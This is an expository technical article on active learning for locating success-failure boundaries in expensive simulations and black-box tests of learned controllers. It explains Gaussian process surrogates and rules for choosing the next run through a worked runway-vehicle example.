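# Active learning for finding the boundary between success and failure in expensive simulations and tests of learned systems

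## What a success-failure boundary is and why finding it takes many runs

Active learning for boundary estimation is a way to find the conditions under which a system works or fails, when each test is slow or expensive. A fast statistical model, fitted to the results so far, predicts the outcomes of untried tests. The next test is run where these predictions leave the most doubt about the boundary between success and failure. Engineers developed the method on structures and simulations of physical processes, and have since applied it to learned systems, whose behaviour comes partly from training on data, such as an aircraft controller that contains a neural network.

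For many machines, engineers can calculate the boundary from physics instead of searching for it. For example, an aircraft flies stably only between a lowest and a highest airspeed, both of which depend on its altitude and design (Yuning He, 2012, *Variable-length Functional Output Prediction and Boundary Detection*, a thesis on an adaptive flight controller). For a controller that keeps adapting in flight, calculation gives only weak and generic limits. Engineers can also prove some properties of small neural networks from their weights, but networks with millions or billions of weights are generally too large for this (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020, *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*). When neither calculation nor proof is enough, engineers treat the system as a black box, which means they set the conditions, run the system and record what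 happens.

### The terms, in a small example

Suppose a neural network steers a small vehicle along a runway and should keep it near the centreline. A test sets two conditions, the starting offset (from 8 metres left of the centreline to 8 metres right) and the starting heading (from 30 degrees left to 30 degrees right). All combinations of the two make up the *parameter space*, here a rectangle. A *run* is one execution of the test at a point x in this rectangle. Each run returns a number, the *performance measure* g(x), which here is the vehicle's largest distance from the centreline in metres.

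A run fails if g(x) exceeds a *threshold* t, such as 10 metres, and succeeds otherwise. The points at which runs fail form the *failure region*, {x : g(x) > t}, which may consist of several separate pieces. The *boundary* is the surface between failure and success. If g changes gradually, the boundary is the set of points where g(x) = t. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (Betti, Chatzi and Tiso, 2026) notes that if g jumps, there can be a clear boundary even if g never equals t.

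To have some numbers to work with, let the vehicle drift outwards by a further 0.2 metres for every degree that it initially points away from the centreline, before the network brings it back. A vehicle that starts 8 metres to the right and points 5 degrees to the right then reaches 9 metres and succeeds. At 15 degrees it reaches 11 metres and fails. On the right-hand side the boundary is the straight line

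offset + 0.2 × heading = 10,

which cuts a triangle off one corner of the rectangle. A mirror image of it cuts off the opposite corner, where the vehicle starts on the left and points left. The two triangles together cover one twelfth of the parameter space. In a real test nobody has the formula, of course. The tester has only the runs.

### Counting the runs

Running every combination of a few values of each parameter is practical for two parameters but not for many. Ten values of each of two parameters make 100 runs. The flight simulator in He's thesis had 11 parameters, and five values of each make 5^11, or 48,828,125, combinations. (The thesis prints this as 4.9 million, which is too low by a factor of ten.) A run of that simulator took several seconds. At five seconds per run, the full grid would take almost eight years of computing, and at three minutes per run, nearly 280 years. The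 grid would also locate the boundary only roughly, because five evenly spaced values leave gaps of a quarter of each parameter's range, and the boundary could lie anywhere in a gap.

When only one parameter varies, bisection finds the boundary in far fewer runs than a grid. For example, if the vehicle's offset is fixed at 8 metres to the right, and the run succeeds at a heading of 0 degrees and fails at 30, the threshold heading lies somewhere between. A run at the midpoint, 15 degrees, fails, so the threshold is between 0 and 15. The next run, at 7.5 degrees, succeeds, and the one after that, at 11.25, fails. Each run halves the interval, so ten runs shrink it by a factor of 2^10 = 1,024, from 30 degrees to about 0.03. A grid that fine would need about 1,000 runs. Bisection needs fewer because it uses earlier results to choose each run, whereas a grid fixes all its runs in advance. Castro,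 Willett and Nowak, in *Faster Rates in Regression via Active Learning*, compare this kind of sampling to the game of Twenty Questions.

Bisection works on a line because one success and one failure enclose a boundary point, and the search can close in on it. In a plane, the boundary is a curve, and finding one point on it leaves the rest unknown. Bryan, Schneider and colleagues explain in *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries* that root-finding methods do not extend easily to several parameters because the solution is then a set of surfaces with infinitely many points. In general, with d parameters the boundary has d − 1 dimensions, and the tester has to cover all of it.

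One can still use bisection by dividing the parameter space into thin strips parallel to one parameter's axis and bisecting along each strip. For an accuracy of one part in 1,000, two parameters need 1,000 strips of ten runs each, or 10,000 runs, where the grid needs a million. Three parameters need 10 million runs instead of a billion. The method always needs 100 times fewer runs than the grid, but each further parameter still multiplies the number of runs by 1,000. It also assumes that each strip crosses the boundary at most once, which is false for any failure region surrounded by successes.

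Castro and colleagues derived worst-case limits on how much the choice of runs can help. They considered functions that are constant except for jumps along a boundary, with noise on every observation. If the tester fixes all n runs in advance, the expected squared error of the best estimate shrinks no faster than n^(−1/d), where d is the number of parameters. If each run may depend on earlier results, the limit improves to n^(−1/(d−1)), which is roughly equivalent to removing one parameter. With two parameters, cutting the error tenfold then takes 10 times as many runs instead of 100 times as many. With 11 parameters, it takes 10^10 times as many instead of 10^11, and both are impractical for expensive tests.

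These figures hold when the tester assumes only that the boundary is not infinitely crinkled. Most boundaries in engineering are more regular than that, and the performance measure usually varies smoothly on both sides of them. A run in which the vehicle reaches 9.7 metres is a success, but it also shows that failure is near, and a statistical model can use such information to fill in long stretches of boundary where no run has taken place. Most of active learning's savings in runs come from this. The number of runs needed still grows with the number of parameters, and Ngo, Phan Trong and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional Level Set Estimation with Trust Regions and Double Acquisition Functions*, identify the exponential growth of the search volume as the central difficulty when there are many.

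### The active learning loop

The procedure begins with a batch of *first runs*, spread evenly over the parameter space because there is no reason yet to favor one part of it. Bingham, Ranjan and Welch (2016), in *Design of Computer Experiments for Optimization, Estimation of Function Contours*, cite a rule of thumb of ten first runs per parameter. The vehicle has two parameters, so it needs 20 first runs by this rule, and one or two of them should land in a failure region.

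The tester then fits a *surrogate model*, a fast-to-run statistical model, to the runs made so far. It predicts the performance measure at any point of the parameter space and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, which gives a normal distribution at every point.

A formula, the *selection rule*, then scores candidate points for the next run. Take three candidates in the vehicle example, with invented predictions:

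| Starting offset and heading | Predicted g(x) | Worth a run? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m, 0° | 0.5 m, give or take 1 m | No: a success almost for certain |
| 7 m right, 14° right | 9.9 m, give or take 0.2 m | Hardly: close to the threshold, but already well known |
| 7 m left, 28° left | 9 m, give or take 3 m | Yes: it could easily go either way, and by a wide margin |

Selection rules differ in how they weigh closeness to the threshold against uncertainty, but any sensible one prefers the third candidate. The tester runs it and gets 12.6 metres, a failure. The tester then adds the result to the data and refits the surrogate model, which changes its predictions throughout the left-hand corner, and starts scoring candidates again.

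Choosing each run also takes time, so active learning saves time overall only if the runs it avoids would take longer than the calculations used to choose runs. In the main application of Bryan and colleagues, a seven-parameter model of the early universe, the program took 20 seconds to choose among 2,000 random candidates, and the simulator then took about three minutes to run the chosen one.

The loop ends when the budget runs out or, as Betti and colleagues describe, when two successive solutions hardly differ. It produces a map that labels every point of the parameter space as a predicted success or failure and shows where the label is doubtful. The version by He also fits simple shapes, such as planes and spheres, to the boundary, so that an engineer can read it as a formula.

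### How this differs from other aims of testing

Much testing of safety-critical systems has a more modest goal. Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks. Falsification looks for any x that makes the system fail. Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failure with the highest probability p(x), given a model of how often each condition occurs. Failure probability estimation estimates the chance that a run fails under that model.

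For the vehicle, falsification could end after one run, at 8 metres and 30 degrees to the right. That run gives the developer a bug to fix, but it doesn't reveal the failure region on the left or how far the vehicle has to stray from normal conditions before it fails. More runs may not help. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most severe one, and leave the others unexplored.

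A failure probability summarizes the whole parameter space in one number. If all starting positions and headings are equally likely, the vehicle's failure probability is one twelfth, the area of the two triangles. That number does not show where the triangles are, and it changes if the vehicle moves to a runway where large offsets are rarer, while the boundary stays the same. Someone who has the boundary and a distribution of conditions can calculate the probability and also find the most likely failure. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) similarly notes that its approach, which estimates the probability by modelling where failures lie, also accomplishes the other two tasks. For some safety questions, a probability is the wrong sort of answer. The test scheme in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous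 Vehicles, Part I* (2026) aims to certify that a vehicle avoids collisions across the full range of a scenario, including the parts that seldom occur, and deliberately does not estimate a crash rate. Since nobody can test every situation, it spreads its test cases over that range according to risk.

Finding the best setting is a different problem from finding a boundary, although the methods are nearly the same. Bingham and colleagues give an example of each. In the first, they looked for the spot in a Canadian tidal channel where a turbine would generate the most power. The best of 20 initial runs gave 109.7 megawatts. They used a surrogate model to choose the 21st run, which gave 159.7 megawatts, the maximum on a grid of 533 locations. The search could stop there, even though it had revealed little about the rest of the channel. In the second example, they looked for the combinations of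 flow volume and friction angle that would send a volcanic flow one metre high over a critical location. These combinations form a curve, which no single run could locate. After 32 initial runs, the method placed the next run close to the predicted curve, at a spot where the prediction was still poor.

Another way to find the boundary is to predict the performance measure well everywhere, but this uses runs in places where the outcome is not in doubt. Castro and colleagues proved that when a function is about equally complicated everywhere and the aim is to learn all of it, choosing runs adaptively cannot make the error shrink at a faster rate than a fixed design. Adaptive choice helps when what matters is concentrated in a small part of the space, as a boundary is. Bryan and colleagues measured the difference on a two-parameter test function with a winding boundary. To classify 99 per cent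 of test points correctly, a selection rule aimed at the boundary needed 106 runs on average, a rule that reduced uncertainty everywhere needed 207, and random choice needed 617. In a four-parameter version, the ranking was the same, but the three methods needed 1,265, 2,320 and 6,254 runs, even with the target lowered to 95 per cent.

### Where the method came from

Statisticians who plan computer experiments had a 1998 rule for finding a simulator's best setting in few runs, and Ranjan, Bingham and Michailidis adapted it in 2008 to trace a contour. Structural engineers needed to trace the same kind of boundary to estimate how likely a structure is to fail. *Active learning for structural reliability* (Moustapha, Marelli and Sudret, 2021) follows their work from fixed polynomial approximations in 1989 to two adaptive methods, from 2008 and 2011, on which most later work in the field builds.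 In machine learning, the cosmological study by Bryan and colleagues was an early example. The fields use different terms for the boundary, but "contour", "limit state" and "level set" usually mean the same thing. *Analyzing high-dimensional thresholds for fault detection and diagnosis using active learning* (He) also uses "threshold surface".

Work on the basic method continues in all of them. *Adaptive Design for Contour Estimation from Computer Experiments* (Shahrokhian, Deng and colleagues, 2025) extends contour estimation to experiments in which some inputs are categories rather than numbers. Where g jumps, Betti and colleagues learn the verdicts directly instead of predicting g.

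## Predicting the performance measure with a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process, the usual surrogate model when runs return a continuous number, treats the values of the performance measure g at all points as random variables with a joint normal distribution. Before the first run, g has the same mean and standard deviation at every point. A run gives the value of g at one point, and conditioning on that value shifts the mean and reduces the standard deviation at nearby points.

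### Covariance and length scale

How far the effect of a run reaches depends on the *covariance function* k(x, x′), which sets how strongly the results at two points x and x′ vary together. A common choice is the squared exponential,

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²)).

Here s is the standard deviation of g before any runs, and ℓ is the *length scale*, roughly the distance over which g stays similar. The values of g at two points one length scale apart have a correlation of 0.61. The correlation falls to 0.14 at two length scales and 0.01 at three. With a short length scale, g can rise and fall many times across the parameter space, and with a long one it changes slowly. For tests with several parameters, *Evaluating Gaussian Process Metamodels and Sequential Designs for Noisy Level Set Estimation* (Lyu, Binois and Ludkovski, 2020) gives each parameter its own length scale, so that a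 metre of offset can affect g differently from a degree of heading.

The squared exponential also assumes that g is extremely smooth. Testers who expect a rougher function often use the Matérn family, which has an extra parameter for smoothness.

### From runs to predictions

Suppose the tester has made n runs and collected their results in a vector y. The matrix K holds the covariance between every pair of runs, and the vector k(x) holds the covariance between an untried point x and each run. With m as the mean before any runs, the prediction at x has mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x):

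μ(x) = m + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − m)

σ²(x) = s² − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x)

The first formula gives the prediction as m plus a weighted sum of the measured results' deviations from m. The weights are w = K⁻¹k(x), and nearby runs usually get the largest weights. The second formula gives the variance, which starts at s² and falls as runs accumulate near x. At a point where a run has taken place, μ equals the measured result and σ is zero. If repeated runs at one point give different results, Lyu and colleagues add the variance of this noise to the diagonal of K.

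The second formula does not contain the results y, so surprising results change the variance only if the tester uses them to refit s and ℓ. Pramanick and Karvonen (2026) point out in *Lengthscale Estimation for the Gaussian Kernel and Deterministic Response Functions* that the variance is therefore a poor guide to the real error if the covariance function suits g badly.

Because the prediction is a normal distribution, the probability that a run at x fails is

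P(x) = 1 − Φ((t − μ(x)) / σ(x)),

where t is the threshold and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. In some tests, low values are the failures. Booth, Renganathan and Gramacy (2023), in *Contour Location for Reliability in Airfoil Simulation Experiments using Deep Gaussian Processes*, simulate a wing section that fails if its ratio of lift to drag is below 3, and the probability is then Φ((t − μ(x)) / σ(x)). In a simulation without randomness, a run at x either fails or does not, so P(x) measures only how much the runs so far leave open. It is not the failure probability of the system, which covers all conditions.

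### Two runs, then a third

Suppose the vehicle from the earlier example starts 8 metres to the right, and the threshold is 10 metres. Only the heading x varies, from 0 to 30 degrees. The tester has made two runs, which reached 8 metres at 0 degrees and 14 metres at 30 degrees. Let m be the average of the two results, 11 metres, and let s be 3 metres and ℓ be 15 degrees.

What does the surrogate predict at 7.5 degrees? That heading is half a length scale from the first run and one and a half from the second, so its correlations with them are 0.882 and 0.325. The two runs are two length scales apart, with a correlation of 0.135. The weights solve

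w₁ + 0.135 w₂ = 0.882

0.135 w₁ + w₂ = 0.325,

which gives w₁ = 0.854 and w₂ = 0.209. The runs deviated from m by −3 and +3 metres, so

μ = 11 + 0.854 × (−3) + 0.209 × 3 = 9.06 metres

σ² = 9 × (1 − 0.854 × 0.882 − 0.209 × 0.325) ≈ 1.6, or σ ≈ 1.27 metres

P = 1 − Φ((10 − 9.06) / 1.27) = 1 − Φ(0.74) = 0.23.

At 15 degrees, halfway between the runs, both correlations are 0.607 and both weights are 0.534. The deviations cancel, so μ is 11 metres. The standard deviation is 1.78 metres, larger than before because the nearest run is further away, and P = 1 − Φ(−0.56) = 0.71.

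Repeating this for every heading gives a map. The predicted boundary is where μ = 10 and P = 0.5, at 11.4 degrees. The true boundary, which the tester does not know, is at 10 degrees. If the tester wants at least 95 per cent confidence in either success or failure, the outcome is still uncertain in a band from about 5 to 20 degrees.

Suppose the tester makes a third run at 11 degrees, close to the predicted boundary. The surrogate predicts 9.90 metres there, and the run reaches 10.2 metres. Adding this result moves the predicted boundary to 10.3 degrees and shrinks the band to between 9.8 and 10.5 degrees. Selection rules use μ and σ to choose runs that are expected to shrink this band.

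### What a measured margin adds

If the same three runs had returned only "success" or "failure", the tester would know that the vehicle succeeds at 0 degrees and fails at 11 and 30, so the boundary could be anywhere between 0 and 11 degrees. The measured distances narrow this range to less than one degree, because 10.2 metres is only just a failure and the other two runs indicate how steeply the distance rises.

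The tester can also reuse measured values when the threshold changes. If the operator later lowers the limit to 9 metres, the tester puts the new t into the formula and gets a new boundary from the old runs. If the tester had recorded only whether each run succeeded at the 10-metre limit, the records would not show which successful runs had exceeded 9 metres.

The size of a result can mislead, though, when a simulation's random scatter includes extreme values. For such simulations, Lyu and colleagues also tried modelling only the result's sign. Betti and colleagues warn that if g jumps at the boundary, a smooth covariance function blurs the jump and can put the boundary in the wrong place.

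### Fitting the length scale to few runs

The narrow band in the example depends on the length scale of 15 degrees, which no tester would know in advance. With the same two runs at 0 and 30 degrees, other length scales give very different predictions at 7.5 degrees:

| Length scale | Predicted g, with one standard deviation | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 10.0 ± 2.8 m | 50% |
| 15° | 9.1 ± 1.3 m | 23% |
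| 60° | 9.5 ± 0.1 m | 1 in 30 million |

The true value is 9.5 metres, so the longest length scale gives the best prediction, but only because g is a straight line in this example. If a fault in the network made the vehicle swerve between 5 and 10 degrees, the same surrogate would give that swerve almost no probability. A length scale that is too long generally makes a surrogate overconfident, while one that is too short makes it underconfident, so that active learning uses runs where the outcome is hardly in doubt.

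Most testers fit s and ℓ by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed results most probable. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of that probability is

−½ (y − m)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − m) − ½ log |K|.

The first term rewards a good fit and the second penalizes needless flexibility. With very few runs, maximizing the likelihood can give a badly wrong length scale. For the two runs of the vehicle, the likelihood is highest at the shortest length scale the tester allows, because one result lies above the mean and the other below it, which would be less probable if the two were correlated. The surrogate would then predict 11 metres, give or take 3, at almost every untried heading, with a 63 per cent chance of failure. This is one reason to make an initial batch of runs before using the surrogate to choose later ones.

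More runs help, but the fit can remain unstable. *A Tutorial Review of Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2026) describes two common faults with small data sets. The fitted s can grow without limit, which produces steep swings between runs, and the fitted settings can switch between different solutions each time a run is added. The tutorial suggests a penalty that limits s and more varied data. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) shows that with many parameters, the likelihood can be so flat that the length scale stays at its starting value during fitting, and suggests a prior that favours long length scales.

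How carefully the software searches for the Gaussian process's settings also affects its predictions. Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *On the Brittleness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Optimization*, compared methods in 3,170 simulations. On one benchmark, the widely used package GPyTorch, at its default settings, often predicted little more than the average of the data, even with 20 runs per parameter. Their own package avoided this by searching on a logarithmic scale from 16 starting points. They also tried choosing the settings that best predict each run from all the others, but with few runs this usually produced overconfident predictions, a serious fault when the aim is to find failures.

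A more cautious approach, described in *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025), is to average the predictions over many plausible length scales, so that doubt about the length scale increases the uncertainty of the prediction. The extra computing is easy to justify when each run takes several minutes. Johnson and colleagues also tested TabPFN, a neural network trained on many synthetic data sets that needs no fitting to the runs. Its latest version was about as accurate overall as their best Gaussian processes, but slower at each prediction.

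The estimated length scale may never settle on a "true" value, however many runs are made. Pramanick and Karvonen proved that for some very smooth functions of one parameter, the maximum-likelihood length scale grows without limit as the number of runs increases.

### When behaviour varies more in one region than another

All the covariance functions above depend only on the distance between two points, so they assume that g is equally variable everywhere. This assumption often fails for aircraft and spacecraft. *Nonstationary Gaussian Process Surrogates* (Booth, Cooper and Gramacy, 2023) gives the example of a rocket booster gliding back to Earth. Its lift changes abruptly near the speed of sound and gently elsewhere. A single length scale has to compromise between the two regions, so it smooths away part of the abrupt change, where the boundary may well lie, and overstates the uncertainty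 where lift changes gently.

One remedy is to divide the parameter space. Gramacy and Lee (2007), in *Bayesian Treed Gaussian Process Models with an Application to Computer Modeling*, developed the treed Gaussian process for the design of a rocket booster. It divides the space into boxes by making cuts, each at one value of one parameter, and fits a separate Gaussian process in each box. For the booster, a typical tree first cuts at 1.45 times the speed of sound and then divides the slower part by the angle at which the booster meets the air. However, each Gaussian process is fitted only to the runs in its own box, and following a change that lies diagonally across the space takes many cuts.

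A *deep Gaussian process* warps the parameter space instead of dividing it. In the usual two-layer version, a first layer of Gaussian processes turns the original parameters into new coordinates, and a second Gaussian process predicts g from those. The first layer can stretch regions where g changes quickly and compress regions where it changes little, so that one length scale suits the whole warped space. Because the right warp is unknown in advance, the most thorough method averages over thousands of warps that are consistent with the runs. According to the survey by Booth and colleagues, this is prohibitively slow for more than several hundred runs without further approximation.

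The best evidence for using deep Gaussian processes to find a boundary comes from the wing-section study by Booth and colleagues. The simulation has seven parameters, and 500 evenly spread runs took nearly 20 hours. When both models were fitted to those 500 runs, a deep Gaussian process predicted more accurately than an ordinary one and gave better estimates of its uncertainty. When the runs were also chosen using the deep Gaussian process, about 200 gave better results than the 500 evenly spread ones.

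The extra flexibility does not always improve predictions. *Gradient-enhancement and Gradient Predictions for Deep Gaussian Process Modeling* (2025) ranks deep Gaussian processes first among the methods for uneven functions, but in its comparison on 10,000 simulations of atmospheric drag on the Hubble telescope, the treed version was slightly better. The survey attributes this to the drag behaving differently past particular angles of the solar panels, which suits the treed model's straight cuts. If g is about equally variable everywhere, a deep model can overfit. An ordinary Gaussian process may also be enough if the boundary itself is simple, even when g is irregular far from it.

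Chang and Sung (2026), in *Efficient Deep Gaussian Process Surrogates via Mini-Batch Latent MAP Estimation*, speed up deep models by searching for the single most probable warp instead of averaging over thousands. On 10,000 simulations of satellite drag, their method took 30 to 40 minutes, compared with more than 200 for averaging, and had the lowest typical error of the five methods they compared. However, it does not account for uncertainty about the warp, so its uncertainty estimates need some care when used to choose runs. Adding a third layer improved accuracy modestly at best and sometimes reduced it.

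### When there are many runs

An exact Gaussian process has to factorize the matrix K, which takes time proportional to n³ and memory proportional to n². Doubling the number of runs makes this take eight times as long. With a few hundred runs of several minutes each, this hardly matters, since one factorization takes a fraction of a second. It becomes a problem when runs are quick enough to do tens of thousands of them, or when there are so many parameters that this many runs are needed.

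One of the two common kinds of approximation summarizes the runs by a smaller set of *inducing points*. According to *Vecchia-Inducing-Points Full-Scale Approximations for Gaussian Processes* (2025), this mainly captures the large-scale structure of a function. That is a weakness for boundary mapping, because a blurred prediction near the threshold misplaces the boundary.

The *Vecchia approximation* keeps local detail. It orders the runs and relates each result to only a few earlier ones, usually the nearest. With k such neighbours, the arithmetic grows as n × k³ instead of n³ (*GraphGP*, 2026). In *Bayesian Statistical Inversion for High-Dimensional Computer Model Output and Spatially Distributed Counts* (2025), 25 neighbours were more than sufficient for simulations related to the IBEX satellite. With 10,000 runs, using 25 neighbours would cut the arithmetic by a factor of about 6,400.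 *A new framework for non-stationary spatio-temporal data fusion of multi-fidelity models* (2026) cites evidence that, for spatial data, Vecchia is more accurate than inducing-point approximations given the same amount of computation. The Vecchia approximation also works inside deep Gaussian processes, and the survey by Booth and colleagues found that combination more accurate and easier to use than deep models built on inducing points.

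## Rules for choosing the next run

Every selection rule in this section scores each candidate x from the surrogate's mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x), then selects the candidate with the highest score for the next run. Different rules can rank the same candidates in completely different orders.

Suppose the surrogate for the vehicle predicts 10.1 metres at candidate A, 10.5 at B and 12 at C, with standard deviations of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2 metres. To keep the arithmetic short, count metres from the 10-metre threshold, so that t = 0 and positive values are failures. All three predictions are failures, but the runs have a 31, 20 and 5 per cent chance of turning out to be successes. Four common rules give them these scores, which are comparable only within a row:

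| Rule | A: 0.1 ± 0.2 | B: 0.5 ± 0.6 | C: 2.0 ± 1.2 | Next run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest variance | 0.04 | 0.36 | 1.44 | C |
| Largest entropy | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.19 | A |
| Straddle | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.35 | B |
| Contour expected improvement | 0.017 | 0.131 | 0.221 | C |

### Largest variance

The simplest rule is to make the next run where the variance σ²(x) is largest. A related rule is to choose the run that is expected to reduce the average variance over the whole parameter space the most. These rules are called ALM and ALC, for "active learning MacKay" and "active learning Cohn", after the researchers who proposed them.

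Both rules improve the predictions everywhere, and neither formula contains the threshold. The largest-variance rule chooses C although C is 95 per cent certain to fail, and it would still choose C if the prediction were 40 metres over the threshold. It also favours the edges of the parameter space, where a point has runs on only one side. *Amortized Safe Active Learning for Real-Time Data Acquisition* (Li, Toussaint and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this in its version of the rule. Because σ does not depend on the results, a tester who kept the length scale fixed could plan every run before making the first, which would lose most of the benefit of active learning.

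### Largest entropy, or the risk of a wrong verdict

If the aim is to label every point correctly, it seems natural to run the test where the label is most doubtful. One measure of that doubt is the entropy of the verdict,

H(x) = −P(x) log P(x) − (1 − P(x)) log(1 − P(x)),

where P(x) is the probability that a run at x fails. Entropy is zero when the verdict is certain and reaches its maximum, log 2 or about 0.69, when P(x) is one half. (Some papers also use "entropy" for the spread of the predicted g(x) itself. For a normal distribution that depends only on σ, so maximizing it is the largest-variance rule again.)

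Several other rules produce the same ranking. A tester can choose the run with the highest probability of a wrong label, the smallest gap between the probabilities of success and failure, or the smallest value of |μ(x) − t| / σ(x). All three depend only on this ratio, which structural engineers call U and have used to choose runs since 2011. For the three candidates, U is 0.5, 0.83 and 1.67, so A comes first.

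A is a poor choice, though. The surrogate already knows g there to within a few tenths of a metre, and a run would settle little beyond A itself. The trouble is worst exactly on the predicted boundary. There μ(x) = t, so the entropy is 0.69 whether σ is 3 metres or 3 millimetres, and the rule cannot tell a stretch of boundary that the surrogate knows well from one that is mostly guesswork. Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee*, point out that a search can therefore get stuck at points very close to the threshold. They put a floor under the distance and maximize

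σ(x) / max(ε, |μ(x) − t|),

with a small constant ε. Once a prediction is within ε of the threshold, moving closer earns nothing and only σ counts. With ε = 0.1 metres the scores of A, B and C are 2, 1.2 and 0.6, and A still wins. With ε = 0.2, A drops to 1 and B wins. The choice of ε therefore matters. In a test with many small circular regions, ε = 0.5 scattered the runs far from the boundary and a very small ε kept them close to places already found. A value of 0.1 struck a balance.

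Cole, Gramacy and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based adaptive design for contour finding and estimating reliability*, keep the entropy formula but change how they search for its maximum. To choose each run, they scatter about ten random candidates per parameter over the whole space, take the one with the highest entropy, and climb from there to the nearest peak. Entropy falls off more slowly with distance from the predicted boundary where σ is large, so the high-entropy strip is wider there and a random candidate is more likely to land in it. A few dozen candidates usually miss the narrow parts of the strip, where σ is small. The coarse search therefore favors uncertain places, which the formula alone does not. This may explain why He rejected entropy in 2012 as too greedy for finding boundaries, while Cole and colleagues found it among the best rules.

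### Straddle and the ambiguity rule

Bryan and colleagues proposed the *straddle* score,

1.96 σ(x) − |μ(x) − t|.

The 95 per cent interval for g(x) runs from μ − 1.96σ to μ + 1.96σ. When the threshold lies inside this interval, the score is positive and equals the distance from the threshold to the nearer end. A high score therefore requires an interval that extends well into both success and failure. B's interval runs from −0.68 to 1.68 metres, so its score is 0.68. C's interval is twice as wide but reaches only 0.35 metres into the success side, so its score is 0.35.

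The multiplier 1.96 is a convention, and changing it can change which run the rule picks. The rule would pick A with a multiplier below 1, B between 1 and 2.5, and C above 2.5. At the start of a search, σ is large nearly everywhere, so the scores are almost uniform and the rule spreads its runs widely. The rule takes very little computation, but Ngo and colleagues note that nobody has shown how fast it converges.

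The Level Set Estimation (LSE) algorithm, which Gotovos and colleagues published in 2013, refines straddle in a way that does allow such an analysis. After each run it calculates an interval μ(x) ± √β σ(x) for every point on a grid, where β may change from step to step. It then intersects this interval with all the earlier ones for the same point. The result, C(x), can only shrink. The next run goes to the point with the greatest *ambiguity*,

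min(max C(x) − t, t − min C(x)),

which is again the distance from the threshold to the nearer end of the interval. Betti and colleagues show that with √β = 1.96 and without the intersection, this is exactly the straddle score.

Intersecting the intervals can change which run is chosen next. Suppose an earlier interval at B was −0.3 to 3.5 metres. Intersecting it with the current interval, −0.68 to 1.68, gives −0.3 to 1.68. B's ambiguity falls from 0.68 to 0.3, so C, at 0.35, becomes the next run. Once an interval lies entirely on one side of the threshold, the point keeps its label permanently, and the algorithm's accuracy guarantee depends on this. Intersection is risky when the early intervals are too narrow, for instance because the length scale estimated from the first few runs was too long, since later runs cannot widen them.

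LSE also needs a grid. Ngo and colleagues found that a coarser grid made the algorithm less accurate, and a finer one steeply increased the number of predictions needed for each choice.

### Expected improvement for contours

Ranjan, Bingham and Michailidis built their 2008 rule by asking how useful a run would be for each result it might return. They draw a band of half-width ασ(x) around the threshold. A result y inside the band earns an improvement of

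α²σ²(x) − (y − t)²,

and a result outside it earns nothing. A result exactly at the threshold is worth most. At a point where a run has already taken place, the band has no width, and repeating the run is worth nothing.

Averaging over all the results that the surrogate considers possible gives the score. With u = (t − μ(x)) / σ(x) and φ for the standard normal density, it is

σ²(x) × ∫ (α² − (z − u)²) φ(z) dz, with z running from u − α to u + α.

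For α = 1, the integral is 0.437 at A, 0.364 at B and 0.154 at C. It depends only on u, so by itself it ranks the candidates in the same order as entropy. Multiplying by σ² (0.04, 0.36 and 1.44) reverses that order. Narrowing the band does not help, because its width is a multiple of σ and shrinks by the same factor at all three candidates.

This rule differs from the largest-variance rule when a prediction is far from the threshold. If C's prediction were 4 metres over the threshold instead of 2, its expected improvement would fall from 0.221 to about 0.007, below even A's, while its variance would stay the same. The rule favours exploration, but not where failure or success is nearly certain.

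He adapted the rule to a surrogate that predicts the probability of success instead of a distance. The contour to find is then where this probability, y, equals t = 0.5. Most of the new runs landed near the boundary and spread out along it, but when there were two boundaries far apart, the rule often concentrated on one of them. A larger α helped but required many more runs, so He used ALM or ALC for about one choice in ten. The expanded formulas in the thesis contain slips, such as σ in one place where σ² belongs, so it is safer to implement the rule from the definition of improvement.

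### Look-ahead rules

All the rules above except ALC score a candidate run using only the prediction at that point. But a run also changes the predictions around it, and a run that locates a long stretch of the boundary is more useful than one that locates a short one. Look-ahead rules estimate how each candidate run would change the whole map.

*Robust Super-Level Set Estimation using Gaussian Processes* (Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer, 2018) does this for a tester who wants the largest possible region that is safe with high confidence. In the vehicle example, a point counts as safe if μ(x) + 1.96σ(x) is below the threshold, which means at least 97.5 per cent confidence in success. The score of a candidate x⁺ is the expected number of grid points that will count as safe after a run there, minus the number that count now.

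This looks as if it would require simulating many possible results at every candidate. It does not, because the result at x⁺ has no effect on the new standard deviation at x, and the new mean at x moves in proportion to that result. Before the run, the shift in the mean at x therefore has a normal distribution with standard deviation

s(x) = |Cov(x, x⁺)| / σ(x⁺),

where Cov(x, x⁺) is the covariance of g at the two points, given the runs so far. (If results are noisy, the noise variance joins σ²(x⁺) under a square root.) The new variance at x is σ²(x) − s²(x). Writing σ⁺(x) for its square root, the probability that x will count as safe is

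Φ((t − μ(x) − 1.96 σ⁺(x)) / s(x)).

If the prediction at a point has a mean of 9 metres and a standard deviation of 0.6 metres, its upper limit is 10.18 metres, so the point does not yet count as safe. If the prediction for the candidate run also has a standard deviation of 0.6 metres, and its correlation with the prediction at this point is 0.8, then s is 0.48 metres and σ⁺ is 0.36 metres. After the run, the point will count as safe if its mean is below 10 − 1.96 × 0.36 = 9.29 metres, which has a probability of Φ(0.29 / 0.48), or 73 per cent. Adding up these probabilities over the grid gives the expected size of the safe region.

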